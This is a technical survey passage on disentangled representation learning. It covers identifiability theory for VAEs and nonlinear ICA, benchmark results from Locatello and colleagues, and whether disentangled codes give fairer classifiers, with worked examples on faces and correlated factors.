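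Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that this guarantee disappears when the mixing is nonlinear. They built on a construction that Darmois published in the 1950s. For two pixels with brightness x₁ and x₂, it defines

z₁ = P( X₁ ≤ x₁ )
z₂ = P( X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁ )

The first component, z₁, is the quantile of pixel 1's brightness among all photographs. The second, z₂, is the quantile of pixel 2's brightness among photographs in which pixel 1 is equally bright. The two components are independent because z₂ is uniformly distributed whatever the brightness of pixel 1. But z₁ is just a rescaled pixel, whose brightness may depend on lighting, pose, skin and hair at once. Starting with pixel 2 instead gives a different pair of independent components. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that any observed variable could count as a component if independence were the only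 criterion.

Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that an ordinary VAE has both problems, since its decoder is nonlinear and its prior is normal. They recommend treating it as a nonlinear version of principal component analysis (PCA), in which only the low-dimensional surface that the code describes is meaningful, not the separate coordinates. When they mixed four signals nonlinearly, a VAE did not recover them. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which uses the order of the observations in time, did, but a collection of single photographs has no such order.

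### Why beta-VAEs often separate factors anyway

Despite the theorem, beta-VAEs trained on standard test datasets often put individual factors in individual dimensions. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace this to the usual practice of making the encoder's noise independent between dimensions, which researchers probably adopted for computational convenience. They first prove that rotating the latent space does not change the general VAE loss if the encoder and decoder are adjusted to match. But independent noise has a diagonal covariance matrix, which rotation generally makes non-diagonal.

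The effect follows from two terms of the loss. Let J_j be the vector of pixel changes that a small step along latent dimension j causes, divided by the size of the step. Together these vectors are the columns of the decoder's Jacobian matrix. Encoder noise with standard deviation σ_j blurs the reconstruction, which adds σ_j²·‖J_j‖²/(2v) nats to the loss, where v is the decoder's noise variance. Making the noise smaller adds −β·log σ_j through the KL term. If the noise is small, the best compromise is σ_j² = βv/‖J_j‖². Apart from constants, the cost is then

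β · Σ_j log ‖J_j‖

which is β times the logarithm of the product of the column lengths. By Hadamard's inequality, this product is never smaller than the volume of the box that the columns span, and it equals the volume only if the columns are perpendicular. Rotating the latent space changes the lengths but not the volume. The loss is therefore lowest when the latent dimensions change the picture in perpendicular directions, as the components of PCA do.

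If the background contributes a variance of 4 to photographs of faces and head direction contributes 1, a separated code has columns of length 2 and 1, with a product of 2. Turning the code by 45 degrees gives both columns a length of 1.58 and raises the product to 2.5. The mixed code's loss per photograph is 0.22 nats higher at β = 1 and 0.89 nats higher at β = 4. With variances of 1.1 and 1, the difference at β = 1 shrinks to about 0.001 nats, and with equal variances it is zero.

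Dimensions that carry no information do not affect this argument, as long as the decoder ignores them. Rolínek and colleagues found on several tasks that VAEs reach this state early in training. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) notes, as an example, that moving a shape in dSprites usually changes more pixels than resizing it, so the loss can separate position from size.

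Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, works out two conditions a decoder must meet for full disentanglement, which he defines as each latent dimension controlling one independent component of the data. Different dimensions must change the image in perpendicular directions, and the strength of each dimension's effect must not depend on the values of the others. If both conditions hold, the components are unique up to order and sign. The second condition is hard to meet for faces, because a smile changes fewer pixels in profile than in a frontal portrait.

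Allen also shows that a diagonal encoder distribution encourages these properties on average over the codes it produces for a photograph, but not necessarily at every point. In a linear experiment, VAEs with diagonal covariance matrices and VAEs with unrestricted ones both learned the data, but only those with diagonal matrices lined up their latent axes with the independent components.

### Altered datasets on which the methods fail

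If beta-VAEs succeed because the factors in the test datasets happen to lie along the directions that the loss favours, a small change to the images should make the models fail. Zietlow and colleagues made such a change to dSprites and to 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes with a coloured object in a room.

They trained beta-VAEs several times on each dataset and picked the most and the least disentangled model. Then they froze the two encoders and trained another network to add a faint pattern to every image. The pattern made the image easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one. It depended on the image's factor values but didn't change them, and its amplitude was at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on 3DShapes. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size.

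They then trained new models on all versions, with ten random seeds each. The table gives the average mutual information gap (MIG):

| Method | dSprites | dSprites, altered | dSprites, noise | 3DShapes | 3DShapes, altered | 3DShapes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
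| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

An ordinary autoencoder, whose axes have no preferred direction, scored 0.09 on dSprites and 0.06 on 3DShapes. On the altered images, beta-VAE therefore did no better than this baseline on dSprites and only slightly better on 3DShapes.

The 3DShapes results are clearer because random noise did not harm any of the VAE methods there. On dSprites, noise alone lowered beta-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.14 and hurt FactorVAE more than the targeted pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues explain that dSprites images vary little, so noise hides weak factors such as orientation.

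Stronger penalties restored some of the lost performance, but only once the models had begun to switch off dimensions they needed to represent all the factors. SlowVAE, which assumes that few factors change from one video frame to the next, also failed on 3DShapes, although its factors are identifiable in theory. The alterations did not lower the scores of PCL, which is not a VAE.

Whether real photographs have the convenient structure of the test datasets remains an open question, according to Zietlow and colleagues.

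### Conditions under which factors are identifiable

In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) turned the accidental preference of VAEs into an explicit assumption. They proved that factors are identifiable without labels under two conditions, even if the factors are statistically dependent.

The orthogonality condition requires that, at every point, changing one factor alters the observation in a direction perpendicular to the change that any other factor causes. The function that generates the data from the factors must also be invertible and real-analytic, so its behaviour near one point determines it everywhere. Finally, if the angle between the axes of any two generating functions that explain the same data varies from place to place, at least some of that variation must appear when one factor moves at a time, rather than only when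 several move together. Simon and colleagues justify this last requirement by arguing that each mechanism should belong to an individual factor, not just to a group of factors.

Under the combination condition, each factor has a limited range and can take any value in that range, whatever values the other factors take. Some combinations may be much rarer than others, so the factors can be correlated.

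The example of s and t shows why both conditions are needed. Suppose the two factors are uniform on a square and the observation is the pair (s, t). The rotated coordinates u and w still satisfy the orthogonality condition. But the square becomes a diamond, in which w can take only one value when u is at its maximum, so the combination condition rules these coordinates out. The four-step construction of Locatello and colleagues fills the whole square, but it bends the axes so that they are no longer perpendicular at most points.

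The proof compares two models that both satisfy the conditions and generate the same data, and examines the function h that translates one model's code into the other's. It runs as follows:

1. Because both models are orthogonal, the Jacobian of h at every point is the product of a rescaling of the axes, a rotation or reflection R, and another rescaling.
2. Because all combinations are possible, one can stretch both sets of codes into a cube, and h maps the cube onto itself. Faces go to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.
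3. Along an edge, R can therefore only swap axes or reverse their direction. It cannot mix them, and it stays constant.
4. All edges that meet at a corner have the same R there, so moving one factor at a time away from the corner does not change R. By the further requirement, moving several at once does not change it either.
5. Since R is real-analytic, it is then constant throughout the cube. Each dimension of one code depends on exactly one dimension of the other.

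A separate proposition allows independent factors to have unlimited ranges, provided that at most one factor is normal and the generating function behaves regularly at the extremes. Linear ICA has the same limit on normal factors. If two normal factors affect the data equally strongly, as when the observation is the pair (s, t), a rotated code is just as orthogonal as the original.

The impossibility theorem and the theorem of Simon and colleagues are both true, since the first allows arbitrary generating functions and the second doesn't. Simon and colleagues present theirs as a challenge to the impossibility result, but its orthogonality condition is the kind of inductive bias that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary. Simon and colleagues treat this condition as part of the definition of a concept, not as a property to verify in a dataset.

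### Experiments with and without orthogonality

To test the theorem, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks that compute the exact probability of each observation. The data were synthetic vectors generated from three, six or nine factors, either independent or dependent, by one of two kinds of orthogonal function. Half of the models were trained for likelihood alone. The others also had a penalty that is zero only if the columns J_j of the Jacobian J are perpendicular. This penalty is the gap in Hadamard's inequality, Σ_j log ‖J_j‖ − log |det J|, which the diagonal encoder of a VAE reduces implicitly. Each of the 24 combinations of settings had 30 runs.

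All models fitted the data about equally well, but the unconstrained flows consistently failed to recover the factors. Those with the orthogonality penalty often came close to perfect recovery, and they did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. For six independent factors, Simon and colleagues also trained two kinds of VAE:

| Score | Unconstrained flow | Orthogonal flow | VAE | Beta-TCVAE |
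|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the true factors | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| MIG | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| DCI Disentanglement | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The unconstrained flow's code contained nearly all the information about the factors. A predictor using the whole code scored 0.98 out of 1 on informativeness, against almost 1.00 for the orthogonal flow. But the code did not separate the factors, and a fairness split depends on that separation.

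The experiments tested the theory in a favourable setting. The researchers built the data to satisfy both conditions, and the dependent factors came from a mixture that was typically one-quarter uniform, so no combination was very rare. Results got worse with nine factors, because training more often settled on codes that were orthogonal in each small region but distorted overall. An extra loss term that keeps the code within its proper range helps, but requires some knowledge of that range. The penalty also needs the full Jacobian at every training step, which Simon and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for images.

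They therefore approached images from the other direction and removed the orthogonality bias from a beta-VAE. Their beta-FlowVAE has the same architecture and training procedure, but a normalizing flow replaces the encoder's diagonal distribution. The more flexible encoder can match the independent prior better, so if independence were what separates the factors, the scores should rise. Average DCI Disentanglement over ten seeds was as follows:

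| Dataset | Beta-VAE | FactorVAE | Beta-TCVAE | Beta-FlowVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3DShapes | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.18 |

The scores fell by about half on dSprites and two-thirds on 3DShapes, and the other four disentanglement scores also fell. This is good evidence that the diagonal encoder causes much of the disentanglement usually credited to independence. But the beta-VAE itself scored only 0.19 on dSprites, and its scores on 3DShapes had a standard deviation of 0.30 across seeds, so a model with the orthogonality bias may still produce a badly entangled code.

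### Do faces meet the conditions?

Simon and colleagues give hair length and gender in faces as an example of dependent factors, since the two are distinct concepts but often correlated. Their theorem allows this correlation, but it applies to faces only if they also meet the orthogonality and combination conditions.

Two factors can be orthogonal even if they change the same pixels, as long as the products of their changes, pixel by pixel, add up to zero. Sex and makeup are unlikely to satisfy this, because both tend to change the lips and eyes in the same direction. For example, a step in makeup might change the lips by 3 units, the eyes by 2 and the jaw by 0, while a step towards a more feminine appearance changes them by 2, 1 and 3 (the jaw because stubble disappears). The products then add up to 3·2 + 2·1 + 0·3 = 8, which corresponds to an angle of about 54 degrees instead of 90.

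A model restricted to perpendicular directions cannot give each of these factors its own dimension. It could keep makeup as one dimension and use the other factor, minus the part that lies along makeup, as the second. The second dimension then changes the lips by 0.15, the eyes by −0.23 and the jaw by 3, so it is almost entirely about the jaw. A user who deletes it, thinking it represents sex, removes stubble but keeps makeup, which reveals the sex of most people in CelebA.

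One could instead define sex as the differences that remain between faces with the same makeup, hair and beards, such as bone shape. That factor might be closer to orthogonal to the others, but deleting it would leave the cues from makeup, hair and beards in the code. The orthogonality condition suits narrow visual properties, whereas the sensitive attribute in a fairness problem is usually a broad social category that shows in many of them.

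The combination condition is also doubtful. CelebA has almost no photographs of men in heavy makeup or women with full beards. In theory, a very rare combination is enough, because the condition requires only that the combination be possible. Simon and colleagues treat the condition as a property of the underlying process rather than of any dataset, and they acknowledge that a real dataset may be too sparse. They write that if two factors never vary separately in the data, no method can identify them as separate without further supervision. If only a handful of photographs lie in some corners of the cube, a model could ignore those corners and fit the data almost as well. Correlation is a further problem for models with an independent prior, since mixing correlated factors can improve the fit.

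The theorem also assumes that the factors vary continuously. Smiling and hair length do, but CelebA's "Male" label and attributes such as wearing eyeglasses have only two values.

### Finding the sensitive dimension

Even if faces met every condition, the theorem would not determine the order of the dimensions, and ten dimensions can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. It also would not determine how each dimension is stretched, but that is harmless when the aim is to delete the dimension.

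No improvement in the theory can remove the ambiguity about the order of the recovered factors. If two countries have identical collections of photographs, but one prohibits discrimination by skin colour and the other by age, an algorithm that receives only the photographs will delete the same dimension in both and be wrong in at least one. Which factor is sensitive depends on laws and social judgements, which the algorithm can't learn from the photographs alone. Other proofs show a similar limit for prediction, where reliable and misleading features can be indistinguishable without extra information.

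If sex shows in four dimensions out of ten, there are 210 possible choices of which to delete.

Labels can settle that choice if the code is identified. If it is rotated like u and w, we could still use labels to find that s = (u + w)/√2 is the direction to remove, but the separation of the biased part from the fair part would then come from the labels rather than from the unsupervised training.

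## Experiments with a sensitive factor independent of the target

Learning a disentangled code from unlabelled photographs requires choosing a method, a penalty strength and a random seed, which fixes the network's starting weights and the other random choices in training. In the 2019 paper that contains the impossibility theorem, Locatello and colleagues also measured how much each choice matters. They trained 12,600 models on seven image datasets, using beta-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 seeds per strength. All the models had the same architecture and ten latent dimensions, and were trained for 300,000 steps.

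The datasets were dSprites, 3DShapes, images of cars (Cars3D), photographs of toys (SmallNORB) and three variants of dSprites with random colours, a noisy background or a background cut from Munch's painting *The Scream*. All seven include the true value of every factor, so the researchers could compute all six disentanglement scores.

### How much the method matters

The researchers used regression to predict each model's score from its settings. The method alone explained 37% of the variance in the scores, averaged over datasets and scores. Method and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed, that is, from differences between models trained in exactly the same way.

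These shares depend on the dataset and on the score. For DCI Disentanglement, which later turned out to be the score most closely related to fairness, they were as follows:

| Dataset | Explained by method | Explained by method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 41% | 77% | 23% |
| Color-dSprites | 39% | 80% | 20% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 21% | 42% | 58% |
| Scream-dSprites | 50% | 74% | 26% |
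| 3DShapes | 21% | 78% | 22% |
| Cars3D | 36% | 69% | 31% |
| SmallNORB | 71% | 89% | 11% |

The seed mattered less for DCI (27% on average) than for the six scores taken together, but on the noisy images it mattered more than anything else. No method was consistently the best, and no rule for setting the regularization strength worked across datasets. A lucky seed with a poor strength often beat an unlucky seed with a good one.

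### Choosing a model without labels

Large differences between seeds would do little harm if users could identify the good models. Most obviously, they could try using quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term, the whole training loss and the total correlation. The researchers compared the rankings these quantities gave with those from the disentanglement scores, and found some correlations but no clear pattern.

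They then tried to transfer good settings from a dataset with known factors. In each of 10,000 trials they picked a dataset, a score and a seed at random and found which method and strength scored highest. They trained a model with that setting and a different seed, then compared it with a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of trials in which the model with the chosen setting did at least as well as the random one. Locatello and colleagues repeated the test in the 2020 version of the benchmark, which has over 14,000 models and adds MPI3D, a dataset of robotic arm images.

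| Where the researchers tested the chosen setting | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, same score | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Same dataset, different score | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different dataset, different score | 54.9% | 52.7% |

A random choice would do at least as well about half the time. Even on the same dataset and with the same score, the chosen setting lost to a random model in about one trial in five, because a good setting can still do poorly with some seeds. The last two rows apply to someone with unlabelled faces, and there the chosen setting has almost no advantage over a random choice.

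The low figures for different scores partly reflect inconsistency among the scores. The 2020 version shows two models trained on 3DShapes that look about equally disentangled in the pictures produced by changing their dimensions. MIG ranks the first model higher (0.66 versus 0.33), but DCI Disentanglement ranks the second higher (0.94 versus 0.77).

The benchmark also cast doubt on a common argument for disentangled codes, that classifiers need fewer labelled examples to learn from them. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, did not reliably learn faster from codes with higher disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues named fairness as one of the benefits still worth testing, and tested it the same year.

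### How the fairness study measured unfairness

For the fairness study, Locatello and colleagues took the 12,600 trained encoders from the benchmark and built more than 90,000 classifiers on their codes. For each code, every factor served in turn as the target y, and every other factor as the sensitive attribute s. On dSprites, for example, one task was to predict shape without depending on size. The classifiers were gradient-boosted trees, each trained on 10,000 examples with labels for y. Neither the encoder nor the classifier had access to s in training.

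Because they could generate images with any combination of factors, the researchers could fix s at one value, draw all other factors at random and record the predictions. They then computed

unfairness(ŷ) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s TV( p(ŷ), p(ŷ | s) )

where |S| is the number of values s can take. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is zero for every s exactly when demographic parity holds.

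Suppose a classifier predicts each of the three dSprites shapes one-third of the time overall, but for the smallest objects it predicts ellipse 50% of the time and square and heart 25% each. The total variation distance between its predictions for that size and its overall predictions is 16.7%. If the other five sizes share the opposite deviation equally, the distance for each is 3.3%, and the unfairness score, which averages over all six sizes, is 5.6%. With two equally common groups and a yes-or-no target, the score is half the demographic parity gap.

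A code's final score is the average over all its tasks. It reached 15–25% on five of the seven datasets, although s and y were independent by construction. The scores also varied widely between codes on the same dataset, so the choice of encoder matters for fairness even if classifier training stays the same.

Averaging over tasks can hide high unfairness on a single task. The five factors of dSprites give 20 ordered pairs of target and sensitive factor. A code with 2% unfairness on 19 of them and 40% on the last would average 3.9%, which is of little use to someone whose task is the last one.

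### A perfect classifier can be unfair

It may seem surprising that predictions can depend on s when the target does not. Locatello and colleagues prove that this can happen even to a classifier that knows the exact probability of y for every input. Their example has a yes-or-no target, a yes-or-no sensitive attribute and an observation that keeps only the smaller of the two values:

x = min(y, s)

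Suppose, for illustration, that half the people in a collection cover their mouths for religious reasons (s = 0), that half of each group are smiling (y = 1), and that an image records only whether a smile is visible (x = 1). The four combinations are equally common:

| s | y | x | Exact probability of y = 1, given x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (covered) | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 (covered) | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 (uncovered) | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
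| 1 (uncovered) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 1/3 arises because three of the four combinations show no visible smile, and the person is smiling in one of those three. A classifier that predicts a smile with exactly these probabilities does so for covered people 1/3 of the time, and for uncovered people ½·1 + ½·⅓ = 2/3 of the time. The demographic parity gap is 33 points, although both groups smile equally often. A classifier that predicts a smile whenever the probability exceeds one-half has a gap of 50 points, because it predicts a smile for half of uncovered people and for no covered people.

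The choice of one-half for both probabilities is not essential. If a share b of people smile and a share q are uncovered, the gap for the exact probabilities is

gap = b(1 − b) / (1 − bq)

This is zero only if nobody smiles or everybody does.

No representation can fix this, because x no longer contains the information. An encoder receives only x, which has two values. Let a be the rate at which a classifier predicts a smile when x = 1, and c the rate when x = 0. Uncovered people receive a positive prediction at the rate (a + c)/2 and covered people at the rate c. These rates are equal only if a = c, in which case the prediction ignores the image. The study acknowledges in a footnote that disentanglement may not help in such cases.

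Most images in the benchmark are less extreme. If a picture determines the target completely, a perfect classifier predicts y without error, and its predictions are as independent of s as y itself. (Some pictures don't, such as a picture of a square when the target is rotation, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.) When the picture does determine the target, any unfairness comes from mistakes that are distributed differently across the values of s. The encoder may have discarded detail, which calls for a more informative code. A more disentangled code is needed only if the encoder mixed the factors in a way that the classifier could not undo with 10,000 examples.

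### Do disentangled codes give fairer predictions?

The researchers ranked the models on each dataset by disentanglement and by unfairness, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. Higher disentanglement was associated with lower unfairness on all seven datasets for every score except Modularity. The relation was strongest for DCI Disentanglement, followed by MIG, the beta-VAE score, the FactorVAE score and SAP.

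DCI probably comes first because a classifier can pick up little of s from dimensions that each predict only one factor. But part of its lead may come from how the researchers computed it. The benchmark computes DCI from the importance of each dimension in gradient-boosted trees trained on 10,000 examples, and the classifiers in the fairness study are also gradient-boosted trees trained on 10,000 examples. DCI might track the fairness of another kind of classifier less closely.

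Accuracy could explain the link between disentanglement and fairness, because codes with high disentanglement scores also tend to allow more accurate predictions, and more accurate predictions were fairer. The researchers therefore compared each model's scores with the average of the five models closest to it in accuracy and used the difference. For example, if a code has a DCI of 0.60 and an unfairness of 0.08, while its five neighbours average 0.50 and 0.10, its adjusted values are +0.10 and −0.02, so it is both more disentangled and fairer than codes with similar accuracy.

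After this adjustment the correlations were weaker, but most remained, with Modularity again an exception. On 3DShapes, the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores no longer correlated with fairness, and on SmallNORB the same was true of DCI, MIG and SAP. Much of the original correlation therefore seems to reflect how well the codes preserve information about the factors. The DCI result on SmallNORB is also a bad sign, because photographs of real objects are closer to the intended use than drawings of hearts and squares.

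### Selecting the most accurate classifier

The link between accuracy and fairness suggests that one could find a fair code without labels for s by training many encoders and keeping the one whose classifier predicts y best. Locatello and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing a dataset, a seed, a target and a sensitive factor at random. For each draw they had 36 encoders, one for every combination of method and strength. They trained a classifier for y on each encoder's code, then compared the unfairness of the most accurate classifier with that of a random one from the same set. The most accurate classifier was fairer 84.2% of the time.

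This is the study's most practical result, since it requires only the labels that any classifier needs. But 84.2% is how often there was an improvement, not how large it was. The most accurate of 36 classifiers could still have a large gap. The selection also needs a varied set of encoders and the same classification algorithm for all of them. In his doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) repeats the result and warns that it assumes disentanglement is the only thing affecting both accuracy and fairness. Since that is unlikely, picking by accuracy is not guaranteed to be fairer than picking at random.

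Selecting for accuracy also works here because y is independent of s, which is not true for many real sensitive attributes. Under independence, relying on s does not improve accuracy once the code shows y clearly, so more accurate classifiers tend to be fairer. In CelebA, smiling is not independent of sex, so selecting for accuracy would move the predictions towards the 16-point gap in the labels instead of towards a gap of zero.

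### From a correlation to a method

The correlation with DCI is harder to use than the accuracy test, because computing DCI requires the true factors, including s. A company without sex labels for its photographs cannot compute the score. If it had 10,000 labels, it could check a classifier by measuring the demographic parity gap directly and wouldn't need DCI. Without labels, the correlation is at best a reason to prefer training methods that tend to produce disentangled codes, and the benchmark found none that worked reliably without labels.

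Correlations of this kind also depend on which models one compares, and the researchers say that a different set of methods and strengths could change the relation. They also did not make one encoder more disentangled while leaving everything else unchanged, which would test more directly whether disentanglement causes fairness.

The data also limit the conclusion. Locatello and colleagues list as limitations of the benchmark that its images are mostly synthetic, with a few discrete factors that are independent and uniformly distributed, and that there are no confounding variables. Each dSprites shape, for example, occurs equally often at every size and in every position. No collection of face photographs is nearly that balanced. The favourable results therefore come from conditions where separation should be easiest, and even there some codes had unfairness scores of 15% or more.

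### Pairs of images instead of labels

Locatello's thesis also tests whether a weaker kind of information solves the selection problem. He trained 6,000 models on pairs of images that share some of their factors, and compared them with 9,000 of the unsupervised models. Two of the four methods he used need to know which factors each pair shares, while the other two, which he calls adaptive, estimate this from the images. The datasets were dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, 3DShapes and MPI3D.

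The adaptive methods work on one pair at a time:

1. The encoder outputs a distribution for each latent dimension of each image.
2. For each dimension, the algorithm computes the KL divergence between the two images' distributions.
3. Dimensions whose divergence lies below the midpoint between the largest and the smallest count as shared.
4. The algorithm replaces the two distributions of each shared dimension with their average, so the code can hold only one value there for both images.

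The adaptive models were consistently and considerably more disentangled than the unsupervised ones. The best setting was usually β = 1, so training on pairs was enough without a heavier KL penalty. The reconstruction loss, which requires no labels, also indicated which models were good, and codes from models with a low reconstruction loss gave fairer predictions in the set-up of the 2019 study.

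The theorem behind the method requires that, for every factor, two randomly drawn pairs can have that factor as the only one that stays the same within both pairs. Two photographs of the same person with different expressions nearly always share sex, skin colour and bone structure. Such pairs could help to separate smiling from that group of factors, but not sex from the rest of the group. In the experiments, a program built the pairs by redrawing randomly chosen factors, so this problem could not arise.

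### The 2026 comparison on tables and faces

A newer paper, *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (March 2026), uses mostly tabular data. It introduces bfVAE, whose loss combines AnnealedVAE's rising capacity target with FactorVAE's penalty on total correlation. The researchers compared bfVAE with five existing methods on two synthetic tables, one with 15 columns generated from four factors and one with 100 columns generated from six.

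They trained each method ten times and counted the informative latent dimensions, meaning those whose distributions differ clearly from the prior. The table shows how far the largest count in the ten runs was from the true number of factors, together with the average FactorVAE score:

| Method | Count error, 4 factors | Count error, 6 factors | FactorVAE score, 4 factors | FactorVAE score, 6 factors |
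|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfVAE | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| FactorVAE | −1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Beta-VAE | 0 | +3 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0 or −1 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The researchers report that FactorVAE found too few factors half the time and beta-VAE too many half the time. That is two cases out of four for each method, since they analysed each of the two tables in two ways. For both methods the two errors come from the same table, and the two analyses disagree only for DIP-VAE-II. This is weak evidence about beta-VAE and FactorVAE in general. The ordinary VAE, which has no extra penalty, found the right number of factors every time.

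Either error would matter for a fairness split. With one dimension too few, two factors may share a dimension or one may be missing, and with three too many, a factor may be spread over several dimensions. Even a correct count does not guarantee separation, as the ordinary VAE's score of 0.84 on the smaller table suggests.

bfVAE had the best scores or tied for them, but this is partly because it is more flexible. Beta-VAE and FactorVAE are special cases of its loss, so with suitable settings it should be able to match both. The price is three quantities to tune instead of one, and the benchmark had already shown how hard it is to tune even one without the true factors.

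The comparison also addresses that problem with a new index that needs no labels. One version of the index records how much every input feature changes when only one latent dimension moves, and repeats this for each dimension. The index is close to 1 if different dimensions change different features. On the smaller table, it ranked bfVAE first and FactorVAE second, as both label-based scores did, but the rankings of the other four methods differed. DIP-VAE-I was third by the index and last by the beta-VAE score, and beta-VAE was last by the index but third by the FactorVAE score.

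On faces, the index would penalize a code that gave sex and makeup each its own dimension, because both attributes change the lips and eyes. bfVAE had the highest score of the six methods on CelebA, but it was only 0.116. Beta-VAE kept a single informative dimension and scored 0, and its reconstruction error was almost twice that of the ordinary VAE.

The researchers changed one dimension of bfVAE's code at a time and looked at the decoded faces. They found that one dimension mainly controlled sex and another controlled hair style and colour. Deleting the first would leave the second in the code, and the index does not measure how well a classifier could predict sex from what remains.

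## Experiments with a sensitive factor correlated with the target

In the 2019 fairness study, the target and the sensitive factor were independent, so a perfect classifier had no demographic parity gap. But people worry about sensitive attributes mostly because they correlate with the target, as sex does with smiling in CelebA.

Correlation also turns the penalties of beta-VAE and its successors against the user, because mixing correlated factors lowers the total correlation.

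### Why the best-fitting model is entangled

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved that the conflict exists even without an extra penalty. Their proposition covers generative models with an independent prior, such as the ordinary VAE. Suppose that the true factors are dependent, and that some smooth invertible function turns them into variables with the prior's distribution. Then the model can match the distribution of the images exactly if and only if its code is entangled. The argument has four steps:

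1. In a disentangled model, each latent dimension depends on only one factor. The prior makes the dimensions independent, so the model treats the factors as independent too.
2. The true factors are dependent, so the model generates some combinations, such as men wearing lipstick, more often than they occur in the data.
3. If an image reveals its factors, the KL divergence between the real images and the model's images equals the divergence between the true distribution of the factors and the one the model implies. This is greater than zero.
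4. An entangled code avoids the mismatch, because the decoder can begin by turning its independent dimensions back into the correlated factors.

The divergence in step 3 is at least the total correlation of the true factors. When the factors are independent, the disentangled code is, by the impossibility theorem, one of infinitely many that fit the data equally well, but when they are correlated, it fits worse than the best entangled codes.

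Träuble and colleagues object to the view that a code should reflect the correlations in the data. In their example, a model might reasonably merge foot length and body height into a single "size" dimension. They argue that such a model may fail on people of a different sex or age, that it can't vary one property while holding the other fixed, and that decisions based on its code may be unfair.

The proposition concerns the best possible fit, but a VAE maximises only a lower bound on that fit, and other features of the network may make it more likely to learn separate factors.

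### A worked example with two correlated factors

Let s again be how feminine a face looks and t how broadly the person smiles. Both are normal with variance 1, but now they have a correlation of 0.8, about as strong as the one between lipstick and sex in CelebA. A disentangled code (s, t) has a total correlation of 0.51 nats. The rescaled sum and difference have none:

sum = (s + t) / √3.6
difference = (s − t) / √0.4

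The sum has a correlation of 0.95 with s and the difference 0.32. Their correlations with t are 0.95 and −0.32.

Suppose that the two groups are the faces with s above and below 0, that a smile means t above 0, and that a user keeps only one dimension. The table shows how well that dimension predicts the group and the smile, and the demographic parity gap of the smile prediction:

| Dimension kept | Group guessed correctly | Smile guessed correctly | Gap |
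|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 90% | 90% | 80 points |
| Difference | 60% | 60% | 20 points, in the other direction |
| t | 80% | 100% | 59 points |
| t − 0.8s | 50% | 70% | 0 |

Neither the sum nor the difference is a usable fair part. Deleting the sum removes 90% of the variance in both smiling and s. Keeping it gives a gap of 80 points, larger than the 59-point gap in the true labels.

A perfectly disentangled code does not give parity either, because after the user deletes s, the remaining dimension t still predicts the group correctly 80% of the time. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, state the general rule that if a block of the code predicts one factor, it must also contain information about any factor correlated with it.

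In the table, only t − 0.8s, the part of smiling that s does not explain, gives parity. Together, s and t − 0.8s form another code with independent dimensions. This code fits the data as well as the sum and difference do, and deleting s leaves a fair part. The code is entangled by the usual definition, because its second dimension mixes smiling with sex.

A VAE is more likely to learn some of these independent codes than others. If both factors change the pixels equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, the principal components are the factors' sum and difference, and the diagonal encoder noise that Rolínek and colleagues analysed favours them. With small encoder noise, the loss for the code (s, t − 0.8s) is higher than for the principal components by 0.25 nats at β = 1 and 0.99 nats at β = 4. For the disentangled code (s, t), it is higher by 0.51 and 2.04 nats.

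The outcome also depends on how much of the picture each factor controls. If sex (s) changes far more pixels than smiling (t), the principal components come close to s and t − 0.8s, which is the code the user needs. If smiling changes far more, they come close to t and s − 0.8t. The correlation with s is then 0.8 for t and only 0.6 for s − 0.8t, so a user who deleted the dimension most correlated with sex would delete smiling.

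### Correlated factors in 4,260 models

Träuble and colleagues tested how trained models behave by making correlated versions of dSprites, 3DShapes and MPI3D. (Creager had earlier tested a method that uses labels on a biased version of dSprites called DSpritesUnfair.) In each version they chose two factors c₁ and c₂ and drew each combination with a probability proportional to

exp( −(c₁ − αc₂)² / (2σ²) )

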